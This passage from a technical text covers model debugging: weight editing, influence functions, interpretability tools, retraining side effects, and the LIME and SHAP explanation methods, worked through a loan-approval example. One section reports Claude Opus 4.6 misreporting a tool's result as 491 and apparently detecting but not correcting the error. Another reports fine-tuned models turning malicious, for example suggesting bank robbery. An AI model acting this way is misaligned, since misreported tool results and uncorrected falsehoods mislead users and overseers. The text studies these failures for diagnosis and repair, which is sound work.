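### Editing the weights

Once researchers could find where a model seemed to hold a fact, some tried to change it there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave a model sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it would complete with "Seattle". They added random noise to the representation of the subject so that the model no longer gave the answer, then restored the original activity at one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the subject did the most to bring the answer back.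 Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers store facts, and built ROME, a method that rewrites one layer's weights so that the model gives a different answer about the subject.

A year later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the layer that patching picks out is also the best layer to edit. They found almost no relationship. Edits often worked just as well or better in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. This can happen because the layer that information passes through need not be the only place where a change can redirect it. Similarly, the lender's faulty neuron, with parameters 10, 4 and −7, could be repaired by changing either the income weight or the constant, though neither was the location of the mistake.

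More recent work has concentrated on what else an edit changes. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested ROME, a later relative called AlphaEdit and several other methods by letting the edited models answer freely and having another model judge the answers. They also tested SCR, which leaves the weights alone, keeps new facts as text and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, some of the scores out of 100 were:

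| Method | New fact, single edit | Unrelated questions, single edit | New fact, successive edits | Unrelated questions, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3.0 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 13.5 | 46.0 | 8.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 15.5 | 90.0 | 15.5 |

The unedited model scored only 15.5 on the unrelated questions, so AlphaEdit's 8.0 is a loss of about half. ROME did more damage with a single edit than AlphaEdit did with a long series. On mathematical reasoning and other general tasks, models edited with ROME lost only a few points after 10 edits but fell almost to zero after 100, while models edited with AlphaEdit stayed close to the original. SCR supplied new facts better than all the weight-editing methods, but looking up and reading the stored text slows each answer.

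Ren and colleagues propose a geometric reason for the damage. A layer's activity varies much more along some directions than others. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the measure of this variation is more than 100 million times larger for the strongest direction than for the weakest. An edit that shifts the activity by 0.1 is only 1% of the usual variation along a direction that normally varies by 10, but ten times the usual variation along one that normally varies by 0.01. In the second case, later layers receive values far outside the range they learned to handle. For ROME, larger relative changes went with worse scores on unrelated questions, with a rank correlation of −0.91. For AlphaEdit the correlation was 0.03, or almost no relationship. Ren and colleagues call the theory a hypothesis that further work could refute, and it seems to explain some methods better than others.

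Some failures are easier to foresee. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, reproduces an earlier finding that a single ROME edit can make a whole model collapse when the subject is one token long and starts the prompt. In the case it examined, the size of the weight change differed from the normal range by three orders of magnitude, so a simple check before saving the edit would catch it. For smaller side effects, *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict which other facts an edit will disturb by measuring how entangled their representations are. Its scores tracked the observed side effects better than gradient comparisons did, improving rank correlation by an average of 62.2%. The scores would help a developer decide what to test after an edit, but they don't prevent the side effects.

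### Following an answer back to the training data

If the parameters offer no good place for a repair, a developer can look for the training examples that shaped them. The direct way is to remove one example, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can afford to do this for every example in a large dataset. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

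```
influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)
```

Here z is a training example, q is the output under investigation, L is the loss, and ∇L is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. The list for z shows how training on that example pushes the parameters, and the list for q shows which pushes would make the output more or less likely. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a large positive number when training on z pushes the parameters in the direction that favours q. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. One example can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is almost flat, but hardly at all where it curves sharply, because moving them there would raise the loss on the rest of the data. The inverse, H⁻¹, adjusts the pushes accordingly.

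The neuron trained on the lender's incomplete file wrongly approves applicants with high income and high debt, the kind missing from the file. In the simplest version of the formula, which leaves out H, only one of the three kinds of record in the file has a positive influence on this approval. That record is for an applicant with high income and low debt, whom the lender correctly approved, so deleting or relabelling it would make the model worse. An influence function can't identify the cause of this error because it ranks only the records in the file, and the error comes from a missing one.

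The formula also makes assumptions that neural networks usually violate. The main ones, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, are that training has reached a true minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Developers normally stop training earlier, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. Even an exact answer could be unstable, because the effect of removing one example varies with the randomness of training. It can also miss the combined effect of a group of examples.

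The Hessian, H, also has a billion rows and a billion columns for a model with a billion parameters, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three replacements on small GPT-2-type models whose training data they controlled. They trained one model on all the data and a second without any of the sentences that had some property, such as containing a grammatical construction or the two names in a fact. If only the first model learned the construction or fact, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, so a good influence method should rank them highly.

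On average it did, but the reliability varied a lot. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the construction in question. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts, the best methods reached 35% on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. Many of the other highly ranked examples were still relevant. Among the top ten for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

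The experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues also shows why facts are hard to trace. They removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, and many that mentioned only one, then retrained the model. More than half of the facts the full model had learned were still present in the retrained one. Some of the sentences probably escaped the filter, and a model can sometimes guess the right answer from a list of options. But a model also seems able to pick up a fact from scattered hints, in which case no small set of training examples is responsible for it.

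The experiments took 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, although the models were tiny by current standards and the methods scored a sample of about 5 million sentences instead of the full data. Checking the scores can take more computation than producing them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours to retrain models and validate their scores in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They found that removing the most influential sentences reduced grammatical accuracy more than removing the same number at random, which supports the method for groups of examples.

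Tracing seems to work better when the suspect data are a small, late part of training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigates the open model OLMo 2 7B, which began to comply with some harmful requests after a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find the examples behind the change. Filtering out those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour, which matters more to a developer trying to fix a model than any ranking score.

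Finding an influential record doesn't explain how it got its values. Suppose the lender's data came through a script that reversed the debt codes for one branch office. The influential records would contain the wrong codes, but no trace of the script. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines influence scores with data lineage, a record of how each dataset, row and value came about. The system finds the training examples that most influenced a suspicious prediction, then follows them back through a graph of the preparation steps to the code that produced them. It can also start from whole columns, which it ranks with SHAP. In the branch office example, this would lead a developer to the faulty line in the script. But the search starts from the same influence scores, so if they rank the records badly, the developer would trace the wrong ones.

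### Breaking a network into readable parts

Other researchers want to follow the computation itself, which requires parts that a person can understand. The sparse autoencoders that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used split a model's activity into such parts, called features, but Arora and colleagues point out that the result contains approximation errors. An attribution graph shows which features activated which others on the way to the output for one prompt.

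Both tools describe a network's activity rather than its weights, which are what a developer can edit. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each table of weights into many simple tables that add up to the original. Each simple table responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. A training procedure looks for a split in which each input needs as few of these pieces as possible. It then tests the split by removing the unneeded pieces in whatever combination most damages the output. If the output barely changes, the remaining pieces probably produce it. They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and used the pieces to rewrite by hand how it predicts emotions. They call this a proof of concept, and the model is tiny compared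 with those in commercial use.

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained to keep most of their weights at zero. For a set of simple tasks, the part of the network needed for each task was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models with similar loss, and removing that part severely impaired performance on the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for many single weights in such models, but not in an ordinary model tested for comparison. Each explanation still depends on the few other nonzero weights, which is consistent with the earlier argument that a weight has no fixed meaning on its own. These results don't directly help anyone debug an ordinary model, although the 2025 study also trained sparse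 models alongside existing dense ones, with connections that translate between the two.

### Why Claude reported 491

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers gave it a maths problem whose correct answer was 491 and a tool that returned 492. Claude told the user that the tool had returned 491.

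The false report looked like a lie, and an initial look at the model's features made that more plausible by finding some related to bugs and deception. The researchers then computed an attribution graph and found two mechanisms competing to determine the answer. In one, the model attended to the tool's result, where a feature for "ends in 92" was active. In the other, which won, it attended to a calculation it had made while reading the question, before it called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 91" was active there. Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the number from the wrong place and had not set out to deceive.

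The deception features became active after the model had written 491, which fits this account. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. For the token after the number, the oracle described an assistant about to complete a deceptive response. When the researchers let Claude continue the conversation as the user, it wrote questions such as "hmm, are you sure?" The model seems to have produced the wrong report by accident, then detected that it was false but did not correct it.

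This explanation reveals far more than the output alone could, and it affects how a developer would repair the model. A developer who believed the model was lying would train it to be honest, while one who believed it had copied the wrong number might train it to attend to its tools. But the graph for 491 is a well-supported explanation of only part of the computation, and nobody has measured the rest. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the model's preference for 491 the two mechanisms account for, and it reports no experiment in which suppressing the "ends in 91" feature made the model answer 492. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

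In a larger test, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents collected thousands of odd behaviours from ordinary transcripts and investigated each one by editing the prompt and sampling the model again. In one case, a function's misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding mistake. Other agents then had to predict, from a transcript and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a similar tool, but none of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

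Most of these behaviours were simple, and their causes were often visible in the transcript, so the tools added little. They may help more in a case like the misreported 491, where the decisive calculation did not appear in the text. Still, Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. For many faults, the easiest experiment is to change the prompt and run the model again.

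### Retraining and what else it changes

Whatever the investigation finds, engineers usually repair the model by changing the examples or the rewards and training it again. This can change behaviour that the training examples don't cover, because gradient descent only lowers the loss on those examples.

The neuron with parameters 10, 0.6 and −5.6 shows how this goes wrong. It approves the applicant with high income and high debt, whose score is 4.4. Suppose the lender retrains it on that applicant alone, with refusal as the right answer. The applicant's input for low debt is 0, so retraining leaves the debt weight unchanged and lowers the income weight and the constant by equal amounts. After each has fallen by 3.2, the score is −2 and the neuron refuses the applicant. But the applicant with high income and low debt scores only 0.6 more, the value of the debt weight. That score is now −1.4,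 so the neuron refuses the best applicant too. Retraining on all four kinds of applicant would avoid this. Developers mix old examples into new training for the same reason, but they have no complete list of cases for a language model.

OpenAI's models have shown the effect on a much larger scale. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) followed up a discovery that training GPT-4o on insecure code makes it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. They found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same result. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

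To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features before and after the training. They took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and identified 10 that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. They suggest that the original model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training texts. If so, an easy way for the model to learn to give bad car advice is to make a malicious character more active. That would also change its answers on other subjects, which could explain why narrow training can have broad effects.

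OpenAI saw a milder version of this when its models began mentioning goblins. During training, the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction, although the reward applied only with it. The investigators also found that the models had started mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which nobody had complained about.

Training a model to forget something has side effects too. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge, using 352,961 questions at varying distances from the target topics. All eight also reduced accuracy on neighbouring subjects, most strongly on the closest ones. For example, removing virology might make a model worse at questions about allergies. The pattern differed between methods but was nearly identical across four models, so a developer could at least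 learn a method's typical damage in advance. Damage with no obvious connection to the target is harder to look for. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that studies of knowledge editing usually test a predetermined list of related facts, which cannot reveal what an update has corrupted elsewhere.

Broad effects can also help the developer. Wang and colleagues took the model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and trained it for another 35 steps on correct examples. Training on secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Testing only for malicious answers would have missed this problem.

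## How LIME explains a prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) only needs to run the model, while most ways of finding a fault inside a network need its parameters, internal activity or training data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoning that a model can be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around one input. LIME makes many altered copies of that input, records the model's output for each, and fits a surrogate (a simple model that imitates a complex one) to the results. The surrogate's coefficients serve as the explanation.

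### The algorithm

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise and that can be present or absent. In a text the parts are words, even if the model works with long lists of numbers. In a picture they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then represents the original input as a list with a 1 for each part, since every part is present.

LIME then makes altered versions of the input. For each version, it randomly chooses how many parts to keep and then which ones. It deletes the other words from a text, or turns the other patches of an image grey. It runs the model on every version and records the output, which for a classifier is the probability of one class. Each class therefore has its own explanation. In one photograph, Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME's explanation of "electric guitar"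 highlighted the fretboard.

Versions that are closer to the original count for more. LIME gives each one a weight, then looks for the linear model that best reproduces the recorded outputs while using only a few parts. Ribeiro and colleagues write this as

```
explanation = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)
```

Here f is the model, x is the original input, z is an altered version of it, and z′ is that version written as ones and zeros. G is the family of possible surrogates, in this case linear models. L is the sum of the squared differences between the model's outputs and the surrogate's, each multiplied by the weight π. The weight is given by an exponential kernel, in which D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Ω, the penalty for complexity, is zero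 for a surrogate that uses at most K parts and infinite for any other, so no explanation has more than K parts.

LIME chooses K parts with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, because trying every possible set of K parts would take too long. It then fits the coefficients of those K parts by least squares. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one from the Inception network took about ten minutes, because each sample needs its own run of the model.

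Tables of numbers need a different approach, because an applicant's income can't be missing. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software handles this. The software divides each column into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data, and it counts a part as present if the altered value is in the same bin as the original. To make an altered version, it picks a random bin for each column and draws a value from that bin. Because it does this separately for each column, it can produce combinations that no real applicant has.

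### The loan rule at different kernel widths

The lender's rule has only two inputs, so LIME can be worked out by hand for the applicant with high income and low debt. There are four possible versions of the application, and suppose that LIME samples each equally often. A version with one change is at distance 1 from the original, which gives it a weight of w = exp(−1/σ²). For the version with two changes, the squared distance is 2 and the weight is w². Income and debt play the same role in the rule, so both have the same coefficient, b. With a constant a, LIME has to minimise

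```
(1 − a − 2b)² + 2w·(a + b)² + w²·a²
```

Setting the slopes for a and b to zero gives

```
b = 1 / (1 + w)
a = −1 / (1 + w)²
```

The coefficients change with the kernel width, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If all four versions count equally, w is 1 and both coefficients are 0.5. With a narrower kernel, for which w is 0.25, both are 0.8. As w approaches zero, both approach 1.

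| High income | Low debt | Weight | Rule | Surrogate, w = 1 | Surrogate, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | w | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | w | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | w² | 0 | −0.25 | −0.64 |

The coefficients vary because the rule contains an `and`. Losing the high income lowers the output by 1 if debt is low, but by nothing if debt is high, since the rule refuses that applicant anyway. The income coefficient is the average of these two effects, with weights of 1 and w. A wide kernel gives both cases about equal weight, while a narrow one gives little weight to the case in which debt is high. Both averages are valid, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only the coefficient can't tell which one it measures.

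For an applicant who has neither point, both coefficients are −w/(1 + w). That is −0.5 with equal weights and −0.2 when w is 0.25. With a very narrow kernel, both are close to zero, because the surrogate effectively counts only single changes and no single change would get this applicant approved.

LIME does better with the neuron that learned to rely almost only on income, whose parameters are 10, 0.6 and −5.6. For the applicant with high income and low debt, LIME gives coefficients of about 0.99 for income and less than 0.01 for debt. The kernel width hardly affects them because income has nearly the same effect on this neuron whether debt is high or low. For the neuron that learned the rule properly, LIME gives two equal coefficients. Both neurons make the same decision about this applicant, but the coefficients show a developer which one nearly ignores debt.

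### The original test and its limits

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations are faithful by using models they could inspect directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most 10 words per prediction. LIME then selected 10 words to explain the prediction for each test review, using 15,000 samples. On average, it recovered over 90% of the words the model had used. A simpler method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

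This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words in simple models, but the test measured only recall, the share of the true words that appeared in the explanation. If a prediction depended on four words, the other six words in the explanation could be irrelevant without lowering the score. The test also didn't check the sizes of the coefficients, which depend heavily on the kernel width in the case of the loan rule. It had to use readable models because nobody has a list of the true reasons behind the predictions of a model that people can't read.

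Ribeiro and colleagues described two limits of LIME. First, the parts into which LIME divides an input may not be able to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which no set of patches can express. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the result to the user.

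Such a measure is useful, but it isn't enough to choose the kernel width. For the loan rule, R², the usual measure of fit, is 0.67 when w is 1 and 0.89 when w is 0.25. The surrogate with the smaller width has a higher R² because its kernel gives little weight to the samples where the surrogate is most wrong. In the table, for example, it predicts −0.64 instead of 0 for the applicant with neither point.

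### Why repeated runs disagree

LIME can explain the same prediction differently each time it is run, because it draws new random samples. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest trained on breast cancer data, with 1,000 new samples each time. Each explanation listed five features, but only three appeared consistently, and even their order varied. These results contradict the original LIME paper, which described the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because of its sample weights.

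Some of this comes from near ties. In the loan rule, income and debt have equal coefficients, so if an explanation can include only one feature, random variation in the sampling determines whether the applicant sees income or debt.

The weights can also make the problem worse. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, calculated the weights for a picture with 20 patches at LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25. A version with one patch missing gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a typical version, with half the patches missing, gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about 2 samples in 100,000 have fewer than two patches missing, so almost all samples get practically no weight.

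The rest is largely ridge regression, which the standard software uses to penalise large coefficients. For the loan rule, with 5,000 samples spread evenly over the four versions and the usual penalty strength, the coefficients rise to about 0.95 as w falls to 0.03. As w falls further, they drop back to 0.5 at w = 0.0008 and continue towards zero, because the penalty comes to outweigh the samples.

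Tan and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 photographs, explaining each with 10 different random seeds. At the default width, even with more than 2,000 samples, the 20 most important patches from two runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.4. This index divides the number of patches two lists share by the number that appear in either, so 0.4 means the runs agreed on about 11 of the 20 patches. The surrogates also explained almost none of the variation in the model's output.

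More samples can reduce this kind of disagreement. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for tabular data, LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, and gave formulas for them. For two bins, their formula gives 1/(1 + w) for the loan rule, as in the calculation above. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) has similar results. But no number of samples can remove the disagreements that come from the kernel width and the choice of parts.

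### Choices that more samples cannot settle

Some theoretical results about LIME are reassuring. Garreau and von Luxburg show that for a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature. A feature the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. They also think the default width seems reasonable for tables, where it is much larger than for images.

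However, they also found that a coefficient can change sign as the kernel width varies. In a model trained on wine data, one feature's coefficient was positive at some widths and negative at others. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), which analyses a slightly simplified version of LIME, had already described a related problem. Its example model computes 10 times one feature minus 10 times another, so both matter equally. At a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation while the first stayed in.

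Nobody has a dependable way to choose the width. According to *BayLIME* (2020), the best strategy is to try several and see whether the explanations make sense, which encourages people to keep the explanation they expected. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) still found no widely accepted criterion. With many features, closeness also becomes less meaningful, because all the samples are at similar distances from the original. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), Visani, Bagli and colleagues explained a credit model with 100 variables and got small, nearly equal coefficients for almost all of them.

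Changing the number of bins can also bring a feature's coefficient to zero, even when the model uses only that feature. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and its score rises linearly with income. Incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 thousand, and the applicant earns 55 thousand. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient compares the average income in the applicant's bin with the average of the other bins. With four bins, the applicant's bin runs from 50 to 75 thousand and averages 62.5. The other three average about 45.8, so income gets a positive coefficient. With five bins, the applicant's bin runs from 40 to 60 thousand and averages 50. The other four also average 50, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this in an experiment with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

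Binning also gives any two applicants who share all their bins the same explanation, even if the model treats them differently. A small change that moves an applicant into a different bin can change the explanation a lot. For pictures, the explanation depends on how the software divides the image into patches and what it puts in place of the ones it removes. If it fills them with black, a patch that was already black will seem unimportant because removing it changes nothing.

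Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, separated some of these effects on a random forest trained on US census records. For each of 250 predictions, he built a reference explanation by drawing real records similar to the one being explained. Drawing a new set of records changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling the columns, which mixed values from different people, changed it in 20%. Neither change made the surrogate noticeably worse at predicting the model's output for similar records, so a good fit doesn't show that an explanation is the only reasonable one. With LIME's own sampling, the most important feature differed from the reference in 90% of cases, and the surrogate's error was more than twice as large. This last comparison doesn't identify the cause because it changed several things at once.

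In another experiment, Burger tested whether surrogates are accurate near the input they explain. He used logistic regressions rather than LIME itself, and chose inputs on the boundary between two classes. The average squared error was 0.109 close to the explained input but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the test samples were close to the input, so the overall score mostly reflected more distant ones. A developer who relies on a single figure for fit should check which samples it was calculated from.

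### Stabilised variants and what they cost

Fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its samples, makes LIME repeat the same explanation, but another seed could still give a different one. Running LIME several times with different seeds is more informative. Visani and colleagues propose two scores for comparing the runs, which measure how often they select the same features and how well their coefficients agree. The scores can reveal instability but don't remove it, and each extra run requires querying the model again.

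Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME to add samples until a statistical test indicates that a new draw would probably select the same feature. This takes more queries, and the number can become very large when two features are almost equally important, so the method needs an upper limit. On the loan rule, S-LIME would keep sampling until it reached that limit, because income and debt are exactly tied.

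One of the variants in *GLIME* draws samples close to the original, whereas LIME draws them everywhere and gives most of them almost no weight. The variant converges to the same explanation as LIME and was stable with 200 to 400 samples. It is probably the best fix for sampling noise, since it needs fewer queries. But it still requires a kernel width, and the loan rule's coefficients would still range from 0.5 to nearly 1 depending on that width.

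DLIME fits its surrogate to similar records from the training data instead of random samples. This gives the same result every time, but Visani and colleagues note that the surrogate may approximate the model poorly where training records are scarce. Unusual applicants fall in these regions, and decisions about them are often the ones that need explaining.

*OptiLIME* (2020) found that a wider kernel makes explanations more stable but less accurate, and it searches for a width that balances the two. The user still has to decide how much accuracy to give up. *BayLIME* fits the surrogate by Bayesian regression, which can include prior knowledge about the features. This can make the coefficients more stable, but the explanation then depends partly on prior beliefs.

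A more flexible surrogate can sometimes remove the problem. A small decision tree that checks income and then debt would reproduce the loan rule exactly at any kernel width. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses more elaborate trees. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses a curved surrogate and more local samples, and reports lower and less variable errors than LIME. But a tree doesn't give one number per feature, and a large one is hard to read, which defeats the purpose of a surrogate.

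It is hard to say which variant of LIME is best. Knab, Marton and colleagues surveyed more than 40 variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) and found no public code for about half. Many papers compare their method only with standard LIME, so a developer choosing between two variants will often find no direct comparison.

### Reading a coefficient

For the loan rule with w set to 0.25, LIME gives low debt a coefficient of 0.8. This means that the linear model that best fits the altered applications, under the chosen weights, scores an application 0.8 higher when debt is low. If this applicant's debt were high, the rule's actual output would fall by 1, not 0.8. The coefficient also doesn't mean that debt accounts for 80% of the decision, since income has a coefficient of 0.8 too.

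For someone looking for faults, the safest conclusion to draw from LIME is that the model responds to a feature at all. If a feature's coefficient stays clearly away from zero over repeated runs, the model's output probably depends on that feature somewhere among the samples. This can be enough to expose a bad reason, as when LIME showed that a text classifier relied on words from message headers. A coefficient of zero is weaker evidence that the model ignores a feature, since the only feature that mattered in the five-bin example had a coefficient of zero. Signs and rankings deserve some trust if they stay the same over several seeds, widths and ways of dividing the input into parts.

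A coefficient is also not a share of the prediction. In the example, the two coefficients add up to 1.6, and the constant of −0.64 brings the surrogate's total to 0.96, while the rule's output is 1. LIME keeps this difference small where possible, but its formula doesn't require the total to match the output.

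## How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which scores each input feature's contribution to a prediction. Unlike LIME's coefficients, these scores always add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. SHAP calculates them with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing a group's earnings among its members. It treats the features as the members and the prediction as their earnings.

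### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule applies to any group for which one knows what every possible subgroup, or coalition, would earn without the others. The players join one at a time, in random order. Each player receives the amount by which the total rises when that player joins, and the Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. As a formula, player i receives

```
φ(i) = Σ  [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )
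```

Here n is the number of players, v(S) is what coalition S earns, and |S| is the number of players in S. The sum runs over every coalition that doesn't include player i. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two players there are two orders, so each player receives the average of what they add by arriving first and what they add by arriving second.

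SHAP applies this to a model by treating the input features as the players. A coalition's value is the model's expected output when only the features in that coalition are known. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the software fills the gaps from background data, a set of example records. For each record, it keeps the applicant's values for the known features, copies the other values from the record, and runs the model. It then averages the outputs. This method treats the features as independent, which is a problem when they are correlated.

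Take the lender's rule and the applicant with high income and low debt, and suppose that the four kinds of applicant are equally common in the background data:

```
nothing known        v = 1/4
high income known    v = 1/2
low debt known       v = 1/2
both known           v = 1
```

If income comes first, it raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. If it comes second, it raises the output from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. The average gain is 3/8, and debt gets 3/8 by the same calculation. The two scores add up to 3/4, which is this applicant's output of 1 minus the average output of 1/4. This property, called completeness, means that SHAP scores add up exactly to the gap between a prediction and the average one, so the meaning of a 3/8 score depends on the average output.

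Scores can also be negative. An applicant with high income and high debt gets 1/8 for income and −3/8 for debt. These add up to −1/4, which is the model's output for a refusal minus its average output.

SHAP values also differ between the lender's two trained neurons. For the neuron that learned to rely almost only on income (parameters 10, 0.6 and −5.6), SHAP gives the applicant with both points about 0.49 for income and 0.002 for debt. A developer who expected two similar scores would see that something was wrong.

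A single score hides how the features worked together. Income's score of 3/8 includes 1/4 that it would contribute even if debt were unknown. The other 1/8 is half of an extra 1/4 that appears only when both income and debt are known, and the Shapley value always splits such a joint gain equally. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the extreme case of a model that multiplies independent features whose averages are all zero. Each feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its own value. The paper concludes that Shapley values suit models that add up separate effects much better than models that don't.

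### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley value by three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores and the average output to add up to the prediction, which is completeness again. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to get a score of zero. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its score is at least as high in the first model as in the second. According to their theorem, Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties.

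The theorem needs a fourth property, symmetry, which requires two features that contribute equally to every coalition to get equal scores. Lundberg and Lee believed that consistency already implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that it doesn't, and their counterexample also works for the loan rule. If income always joins first, it gets 1/4 and debt gets 1/2, which still add up to 3/4. This division has all three of the original properties, but it gives unequal credit to two features that play identical roles. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proves the theorem with a suitable form of symmetry added. Van Batenburg also points out that the formula printed with the original theorem is wrong, since in one example its scores add up to 1 instead of 2.

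These mistakes can be repaired, and the repaired theorem is a good reason to use the Shapley value once someone has decided what each coalition is worth. But the theorem doesn't show how to decide that. Sundararajan and Najmi list several methods researchers had used, with very different results, and conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems too harsh, because the theorem still rules out arbitrary divisions such as the one in which income always goes first, though it can't show that a particular set of scores is the only correct explanation of a prediction.

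The result also depends on which form of the model's output is divided. The neuron that learned the loan rule, with parameters 10, 10 and −15, computes a score and then converts it into a probability. For the applicant with high income and high debt, dividing the score gives income 5 and debt −5, which cancel out. Dividing the probability gives about 0.13 and −0.37, so debt appears to matter almost three times as much as income, though both divisions are exact. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) found that switching between probabilities, log-odds (such as the neuron's score) and yes-or-no decisions can change the signs of the features' scores and which feature comes first.

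### Choosing the background data

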